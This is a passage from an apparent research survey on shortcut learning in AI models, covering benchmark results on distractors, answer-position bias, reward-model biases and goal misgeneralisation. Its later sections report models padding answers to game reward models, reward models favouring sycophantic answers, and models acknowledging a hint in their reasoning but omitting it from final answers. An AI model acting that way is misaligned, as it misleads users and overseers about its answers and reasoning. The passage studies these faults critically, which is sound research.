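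On Vo and colleagues' pictures of altered objects, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40% and then fell. Extra reasoning may not have caused the fall, because models probably reason longest about the pictures they find hardest. Letting o4-mini crop and zoom with its own tools raised its accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%, and it used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem of unused tools by supplying crops and enlargements themselves. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

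Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small dataset) had by far the largest effect on SpuriVerse. Yang and colleagues split the 124 patterns so that no test pattern appeared in training. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were as follows:

| Fine-tuned on | Real questions, new patterns | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
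| Real SpuriVerse questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic SpuriVerse questions | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on synthetic questions more than doubled the model's accuracy on patterns it had never seen. The test used real photographs, so the model had not merely adapted to the style of the generated pictures. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. Llama-3.2-11B showed the same trade-off, rising from 41.6% to 80.0% on the new patterns and falling from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of the loss in both models but reduced the gain on the new patterns.

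Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to use the whole scene, and that their performance on ordinary questions had depended on shortcuts. The results also fit a less encouraging explanation. The picture in every synthetic training question contains something that suggests a wrong answer, so a model can do well by learning to reject the most obvious option. That rule, itself a shortcut, would transfer to new SpuriVerse patterns but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious option is usually right. The feature-free pictures that the team made while building the benchmark could distinguish the two explanations. A model that uses the whole scene should do well on them, while one that rejects the obvious option should do worse than it did before fine-tuning.

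## Which shortcuts do language models take?

The first well-documented shortcuts in language models come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier could often get the answer from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the sentences had used words such as "nobody" mostly in hypotheses that contradicted the premise. A year later, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that inference models relied on word overlap, so they tended to conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". Each of these models learned one task from one labelled dataset. Current language models learn from trillions of tokens and then from instructions for many tasks, so a quirk of a single dataset probably matters less. Researchers now test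 whether models rely on cues that run through much of the training data, such as the form of a question, the numbers in it and the order of the answers.

Three faults can produce the same wrong answer in these tests, so a fall in accuracy alone does not show which one caused it. The model may use a shortcut, it may have memorised a similar question and reproduce the old answer, or extra text may distract it, which lowers its accuracy without favouring any particular answer. The newest models in the tests below are GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and DeepSeek-V4, from 2026.

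### The form of a sentence as a cue

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in training data. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most questions of this form are about geography, the form alone suggests that the answer is a place. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a template τ spuriously predictive of a domain (subject area) d when it is much more common in that domain than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as saying that the template makes the domain much more likely:

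P(τ | d) / P(τ) = P(d | τ) / P(d)

To test whether models learn this link, the team fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 sentences stating facts from Wikipedia. The facts covered 17 kinds of relation, such as a place's country or a book's author, and each kind had its own template. The team then tested each model with five variants of the template, first on the facts that the template was used for and then on facts from another domain. The table shows the variants for the Paris question and the accuracy of the largest instruction-tuned model, OLMo-2-13B, on the fine-tuned facts.

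| Variant | Example | Keeps the template? | Keeps the meaning? | Own domain's template | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No | 0.13 | 0.24 |
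| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Using another domain's template cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.40. With its usual template, the model gave the same completions whether synonyms or antonyms replaced the words. Larger size did not help. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, lost 0.51 on exact wording, and the 13-billion-parameter model lost 0.54.

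However, the experiment's design makes this drop likely. The sentences used neutral wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid giving away the domain, so the template was almost the only sign of which relation a sentence was about. In one case, the expected completion for Catalonia was "Spain", but the sentence used the template that had stood for what kind of thing something is during training, and the model wrote "province". This counted as an error, although it fits that relation. The experiment shows that a language model can learn such a link, but not how often the model would follow it when the wording makes the relation clear.

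A model that relied only on part-of-speech patterns should do equally well on nonsense with the same pattern, but accuracy fell to 0.13 in the disfluent row. The cue is probably closer to a familiar pattern in normal-sounding language. Some antonym sentences are also poor tests of meaning. In one, the subject is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment" from the object, which is arguably a double negative.

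Results are mixed for models tested as released. Shaib and colleagues used prompt templates from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data that OLMo-2 was trained on. The table shows accuracy on Sentiment140, a set of short messages that the model labels positive, negative or neutral. Each cell gives accuracy for in-domain prompts first, then for cross-domain ones.

| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
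|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

These figures need careful interpretation because "in-domain" here means a template with which the model had already answered correctly, and "cross-domain" means one with which it had not. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close synonym, whatever the cause, so this split would produce a drop in any model that is sensitive to wording. The samples also seem very small. GPT-4o's in-domain scores are all multiples of 1/16 after rounding, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of 1/14. If it answered only 16 and 14 prompts, chance alone could easily move the difference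 by 17 points, and its drop on synonyms is 33 points. The same reasoning suggests 39 and 21 prompts for OLMo-2-7B, whose 37-point drop is harder to attribute to chance. Llama-4-Maverick's score does not fall on synonyms, but that score is 0.33, which is what guessing among three labels would give.

GPT-4o's results on a second dataset, the inference task e-SNLI, are stranger. With in-domain templates, it scored 0.89 on both the antonym and disfluent prompts but only 0.44 on the synonym prompts. A response counted as correct if it contained the right label, so a long, confused answer that mentions all three labels might score better than a short wrong one. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models. They also found that this kind of reliance on form can make a model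 less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A shortcut best explains the fine-tuned models' results, because their training data linked templates to domains by design. It is also a plausible explanation for OLMo-2-7B's results on Sentiment140. Memorised answers would give similar scores with every template, and Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama-4-Maverick's flat results on e-SNLI this way. Unfamiliar wording could also have lowered scores by distracting the models. A better test would sort the templates by where they occurred in training, regardless of the model's answers, and add equally unusual templates with no link to any domain. If the model relies on a shortcut, its score should drop more with templates from the wrong domain than with these neutral ones.

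### Irrelevant details in mathematics problems

In school mathematics problems, nearly every number in the text is needed for the answer, a pattern that pupils also learn to exploit. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when this pattern doesn't hold. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each template, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

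Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original GSM8K questions than they typically did on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. Memorisation could also explain why changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers, since a memorised answer is still correct when only the names change. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B.

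GSM-Symbolic also treats the spread of scores across its question sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, but chance could explain a gap that size. If a model gets each question right 80% of the time, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18. The gap is somewhat smaller if some questions are always easy, but 12 points still isn't surprising.

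GSM-NoOp tests for a shortcut more directly by adding a statement to math problems that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested lost accuracy on these questions, and Phi-3-mini lost over 65%.

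A shortcut that turns every number into an operation would explain the answer 185. A distracted model would make more varied mistakes, and a memorised answer would belong to a different version of the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra statement, in the prompt. Most of the models they highlight did no better, even though the examples showed exactly which steps were needed, while some weaker models improved a lot. Their conclusion that current language models cannot reason logically goes further than this evidence, because a model can have a habit of using every number and still reason soundly once the relevant numbers have been chosen. Researchers could test for the shortcut by counting how often the wrong answer equals the right one plus or minus the irrelevant number, and by comparing the effect of adding a sentence that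 contains a number with that of adding one of the same length that doesn't.

Later work suggests that larger models do better on altered problems. *GSM-Plus*, another set of altered grade-school questions, changes numbers, wording and other features. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B stayed above 85% on most kinds of change. They did notably worse on the "critical thinking" variants, which leave out a fact needed for the solution. Producing a number anyway is again consistent with a learned assumption that every problem has an answer. When problems contain irrelevant numbers, the type of distractor matters. *DAGGER* (2026) introduces a set of Bangla problems with extra sentences that count the same kind of object, but for other people or places. To dismiss these sentences, a model must work out which person or place the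 question is about, whereas it can dismiss a random sentence as off topic.

Reasoning models from 2025 still lose accuracy when the prompt contains irrelevant material. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of text to 11 benchmarks: a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to look relevant to the question without helping to solve it. The table shows accuracy on AIME25, which contains problems from a competition for strong school pupils.

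| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

Distraction explains most of these losses better than a shortcut does. A random document contains no cue to the answer, but it hurt four of the five models about as much as the hard negative did, or more. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, and checking its wrong answers would show whether it took numbers or steps from the hard negative. The strongest models' drops of 4 to 7 points on AIME25 amount to only one or two of its 30 problems.

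Misleading text lowered scores far more on questions that require looking something up. On one such benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% without added text, 81% with a random document and 33% with a hard negative. A model is supposed to trust the documents in this kind of task, so the hard negative may work more like false evidence than like a spurious cue. The drop of up to 80% that Lee and colleagues report overstates the typical loss. It is the fall in a small model's harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight, and one of that model's scores fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The same model's ordinary average over the 11 benchmarks fell by about 45%.

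### Answer position and other cues in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, a model can favour an option because of its letter or its position in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two. "A" may be a more common token than "D", or the last option may have more influence because the model read it most recently. *SCOPE* (2025) found that the older ChatGPT and Llama models it tested tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last.

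The most extensive recent measurements come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They used MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and ran it four times, with every correct answer first at A, then at B, C and D. Their measure is

gap = highest accuracy over the four positions − lowest accuracy over the four positions

The table gives this gap in percentage points, with the models' separate thinking modes switched off. The last column covers translations into Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

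| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step by step | Step by step after five examples | Step by step, worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
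| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but apart from the smallest model, which is clearly the worst, the trend is weak. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 both had larger gaps than Qwen3-32B. The results in other languages are based on 1,425 questions each, so chance would produce a gap of at most about 2 points for a model with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V4's gaps are close to that level, but GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese is far above it.

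They also hid one useful document among 20. The gaps were mostly below 5 points for the larger models, whereas earlier work found drops of over 20 points for GPT-3.5 when the document was in the middle. This is probably a limit on how well models use long texts rather than a shortcut, since a document's position is unrelated to the answer.

A model's preference for an answer position is a shortcut only if position predicted the correct answer at some point in training. Training on questions written by language models makes such a correlation more likely. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models place the correct answer unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C, while nearly all of them rarely used D.

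When models wrote the questions, removing the letters led them to put even more of the correct answers first, which suggests that both letter and position matter. When models answer questions, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the cause of the preference as disputed, though it cites evidence that the letter matters more than the position. Moving the right answer from A to D changes both its letter and its position. To separate the two, a tester could keep the options in place, label them C, A, D, B, and check whether the model's preference follows the letter or stays with the position.

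Shuffling the answer options can miss a model's preference for one position. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is at A and 70% of the time when it is at any of the other four positions. If correct answers are spread evenly across positions, the model scores 74%, and any shuffle that keeps them evenly spread will leave its score about the same. This limits what one can conclude from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test and found that shuffling the choices had no meaningful effect. Ku also checked how often the models chose each letter, which is more informative. But the strongest models were right on over 95% of questions, so a preference for one letter could have caused few errors.

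Ku's study is better evidence against memorisation because its main exam dates from April 2025, after the training cutoffs of all eight models. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on it and 98.8% on ten older exams, and the other large models also scored about the same on the new and old exams. Memorised questions therefore can't explain these scores. The wording of the options can still hint at the answer in other tests, as it did when Gu and colleagues withheld the images from GPT-5.

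### Cues from post-training data

After pretraining, developers train a language model further on examples of good answers or on judgements about which answers are better. This post-training data can introduce new correlations. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added such correlations and compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked as desirable or undesirable. None of these methods needs a separate reward model, whose shortcuts are the subject of the next section.

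Shuieh and colleagues planted two kinds of flaw in training data. In "feature ambiguity", good answers contain something unnecessary that bad ones lack, such as a date in answers about a document. In "distributional narrowness", the good answers cover only a small part of the task. For instance, every correct answer in one mathematics set lies between 1 and 5, which the team arranged partly by adding instructions such as dividing the result by 20. They made nine datasets, planted the flaw in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and trained Llama 3 models of three sizes with each of three methods. They tested the resulting 162 models on ordinary questions without the restrictions.

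More contamination clearly lowered accuracy when every preferred answer in the flawed examples was "no answer", but accuracy on the mathematics tasks changed little and sometimes rose. DPO and KTO did better than SFT in mathematics, while SFT did better on most questions about documents, often scoring between 0.40 and 0.48 compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for the other two. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that preference training overemphasises whatever separates good answers from bad ones. This makes sense for DPO, because if every preferred answer contains a date and no rejected one does, each pair rewards the model for adding a date. SFT doesn't use the rejected answers, so the model learns the date as only one of many parts of an answer.

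The evidence for a shortcut is indirect, because the study reports accuracy, not how often the models used the planted cue. A model that has learned to reply "no answer" has followed its training examples, which contained no better rule. Lower accuracy may also come from fine-tuning on a narrow task, which can damage other abilities even without a spurious cue. Training a model on the same questions without the flaw would show how much damage the fine-tuning itself does. Counting how often the model gives unnecessary dates, or answers between 1 and 5 to problems with larger solutions, would show directly whether it had learned the cue. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since the test questions differ from the training examples.

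### Does reasoning before answering help?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, either in response to a prompt (chain-of-thought prompting) or because developers trained them to produce a long "thinking" text first. This gives a model a chance to reject its first guess.

Step-by-step reasoning most clearly reduces models' reliance on answer position. Asking for it reduced Qwen3-235B's gap from 12.1 to 2.7 points and DeepSeek-V4's from 8.1 to 1.5. Li and colleagues also found that thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2 less sensitive to position, and they describe thinking models as nearly immune. However, they tested thinking mode only on DeepSeek models, and GPT-5.2's gap did not shrink with step-by-step reasoning. *GYROval* says that chain-of-thought prompting fails to eliminate option bias. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results if "eliminate" means remove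 entirely, since most of the gaps they measured shrank but did not disappear.

Ku found that switching off thinking lowered accuracy on the law school test by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning questions. This shows that reasoning helps with difficult questions, but it doesn't show that the models would otherwise have used shortcuts.

Reasoning can also make a model pay more attention to a misleading cue, though the effect depends on the cue and the model. Lee and colleagues report that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer. This may partly be because models reason longest about the questions they find hardest, as with the altered pictures in the previous section. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) addresses this by controlling how long models reason. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on tasks that the researchers had designed to produce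 this effect. On nine older tasks that had exposed weaknesses in larger models, it mostly helped Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 or made no difference. In one of these tasks, Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous phrase in an unusual way instead of reciting it. Longer reasoning helped o4-mini and o3 resist the memorised ending, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

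Sometimes a model can reason well but doesn't recognise the problem. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 the same kind of logic puzzle in standard notation and as a question about a menu. In the menu version, R1 still searched, backtracked and corrected itself, but it struggled to translate the puzzle into standard notation, which it could probably handle better. This resembles the dependence on familiar sentence forms that Shaib and colleagues found, though the unfamiliar wording may have made the puzzle harder. Giving R1 a correct translation of the menu would show whether it failed only at translating the puzzle or also at solving it.

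A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to the cues it used. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Tracing the model's internal components showed that it combined calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model could leave a spurious cue out of its explanation in the same way, although this lookup wasn't spurious, because it helped produce the right sum.

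To test whether models disclose the shortcuts they take, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the thinking text with the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A person who reads only the answer would hardly ever learn about the hint. According to Ku, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return only a summary of their thinking. The measurement is uncertain, since one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%. Much of the disagreement was about hints that appeal to the user's opinion or to consistency.

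*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even when it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. The hint might lead the model to look for arguments for the hinted option, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The paper tested small models by telling them that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, then examined the cases where they switched to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* partly agrees. It treats an explanation with omissions as incomplete but allows that the stated steps may still affect the answer. Completeness matters for detecting shortcuts, though, because the omitted part may be the spurious cue.

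Testing a model on the same question with and without a hint, a counterfactual pair, can reveal a shortcut without relying on the model's explanation. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is correct with the hint but wrong without it. One comparison isn't enough for a model whose answers vary. If it solves a question half the time with or without the hint, a single attempt at each version will produce this pattern in 25% of cases. Repeating both versions many times would show whether the hint changes the success rate, but the tester still has to know which hint to remove.

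## What happens when the training signal itself rests on a spurious correlation?

When the training signal rests on a spurious correlation, the model learns to produce the spurious feature. In the image datasets described earlier, the labels were correct, but the model learned the wrong rule from them. Open-ended answers have no such labels, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. If the score depends partly on length or flattery, the chatbot will learn to write long or flattering answers.

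### Learning a score from pairs of answers

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, and a person or a language model marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

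loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), summed over all pairs

This is empirical risk minimisation with the preference as the label, so any feature that helps distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones lowers the loss. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, the labels record which answer won but not why. Thorough answers tend to be longer and have more paragraphs than careless ones. Correct answers often sound confident, and when the user is right, a correct answer agrees with the user. These features can therefore predict preference even if nobody values them for their own sake.

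The chatbot, called the policy at this stage, then trains on the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the usual objective as the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. The policy that maximises it is

P(answer) ∝ P_original(answer) × exp(score / β)

Suppose every training pair contains one answer that is 100 words longer than the other, and annotators preferred the longer one in 65% of pairs because it was usually more thorough. A reward model that has learned only length will score the longer answer higher by ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. Now suppose the chatbot can write two equally good versions of an answer, one padded with 100 words of repetition, and originally writes each half the time. After training with β = 0.1, the odds of the padded version are e^(0.62 / 0.1), or about 490 to 1. Length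 predicted the preferred answer in 65% of the training pairs, but the chatbot now pads 99.8% of its answers without improving them.

The reward model can also extrapolate the effect of length. If its score rises linearly with length, 500 extra words add 3.1, and the model predicts that 96% of annotators would prefer the padded answer. No training pair differed in length by that much, so nothing in the data contradicts the prediction. A real reward model also responds to the content of an answer, which weakens the effect.

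### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, including one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics questions, each with a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a padded version of the correct answer (477). A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and preferred the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

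To test the effect of confidence, the team used counterfactual pairs in which one answer began with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, but the preference for unhedged wrong answers is harder to justify.

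The test for agreement with the user added a suggested answer to each question. It included only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
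| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Because of the selection, the ideal result is 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The second column also shows a problem with the test. DeBERTa fell from 100% correct to 60.2% when the user suggested the right answer, which a preference for agreement can't explain. Merely changing the question seems to disrupt its rankings, and this could account for some of its errors in the first column too. Adding a neutral sentence instead would show how many. The evidence of sycophancy is clearer for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which favored the user's answer almost always when it was right and more than half the time when it was wrong.

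*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes a similar approach with free-form answers. For each question containing a misconception, the researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. For a significant portion of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score, so training on those scores would reinforce the error.

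Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend weakly on how closely an answer resembles the style of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in reward ranks, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly let a language model choose the preferred answer, because human annotators are slow and expensive. A model comparing two answers can favour one because of its position. Testers can detect this by swapping the order and checking whether the verdict changes, then discard the verdicts that do. Swapping doesn't help with a preference for length, because a model that favours the longer answer will pick it in either order.

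Instructions don't necessarily remove such preferences. *From Constitutions to Control* had Gemma, an open Google model, choose between answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these choices, with a separate weight for each behaviour on a list. The weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that Gemma tended to choose the more sycophantic answers despite its instructions. Some of this may reflect qualities that accompany sycophancy but aren't on the list.

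How often the longer answer wins is a rougher measure. In VLFeedback, a dataset of answers about images, GPT-4V preferred the longer answer in 59.8% of pairs. In RLHF-V, where people corrected a model's errors, the preferred answer was longer in 67.8% of pairs. The longer answers may well have been better in both datasets, so neither figure measures bias directly, but a reward model can learn to favor length from either dataset.

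### A reward model that hardly needed the picture

The figures for VLFeedback and RLHF-V come from *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a study of multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model, based on the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2, on each of three existing preference datasets and tested each model on all three. In the third dataset, POVID, the preferred answers are standard ones and the rejected answers are copies with false details inserted. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer.

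| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on POVID but scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V.

To find out why, Li and colleagues removed the images. Models trained and tested without images lost only 1.2 points on average when the test came from the same dataset. Models trained with images but tested without them lost 2.8. The text alone was therefore enough to predict most preferences, even though the questions were about pictures. In POVID, the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could reject any answer containing irrelevant description without using the picture.

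Length explains little of this. The preferred answer was longer in only 31.5% of POVID's pairs, so a rule that favours short answers would succeed there and fail on the other two datasets. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. The amount of data also made little difference. Training on 3,000 VLFeedback questions gave an average accuracy of 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for 79,000 questions.

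The team then split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only reward model got the pair right. The ordinary model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. This gap probably overstates the ordinary model's reliance on text, because some pairs are hard for any model, and two models with the same starting weights and training data tend to share errors.

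Their correction trains a text-only model alongside the main one and gives each pair the weight

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss)

If the text-only model gives the preferred answer a probability of 95% and the main model 90%, the losses are 0.05 and 0.11, and the pair gets a weight of about 0.33. If the probabilities are 20% and 60%, the weight is 0.76. So training concentrates on pairs where the text alone favours the wrong answer. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The remaining gap of about 12 points between the two shows that the correction is incomplete. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained less, at 6.4 and 6.8 points. The weighting also favours mislabelled pairs, since the text-only model is likely to fail on those too.

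### Why optimisation makes the fault worse

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers overstates how well it will guide training, because those answers weren't chosen for their scores. Optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, error accounts on average for half of the gap between the top answer's score and the mean score. Both the gap and the error in it grow with the number of candidates.

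Li and colleagues measured the effect by generating 64 answers to each question and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images, the generating model scored 43.4 without selection and 39.9 when the reward model trained on RLHF-V chose its answers. With the corrected reward model, it scored 44.5. Across three reward models and three benchmarks, selection lowered the benchmark score in three of nine cases before the correction and in none after it. GPT-4o graded the answers, so its preferences may have affected the scores.

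Training a policy can go further than picking from 64 candidates, because each round changes which answers the policy writes. In the length example, the policy's answers can gradually become longer than any the annotators saw.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is always correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues something that only coincided with the goal in training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

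Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. As with the cows on grass, two rules had fitted the training data equally well, in this case going to the coin and going to the end of the level.

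The success rate alone can hide an agent's reliance on a spurious correlation. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent's higher rate may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

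In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents coped with coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20%. Exceptions to the correlation seem to have been more effective here than in Waterbirds, where they made up 5% of the training images, possibly because a network can memorise 240 images more easily than thousands of generated levels. They worked less well in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese appeared across quite a large region during training.

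An agent can get a low reward because it has lost its skills or because it is pursuing the wrong goal, so researchers need to check its behavior to tell which. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this in a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn a reward. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was still good at collecting keys but overvalued them.

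### Option A: a test in language models

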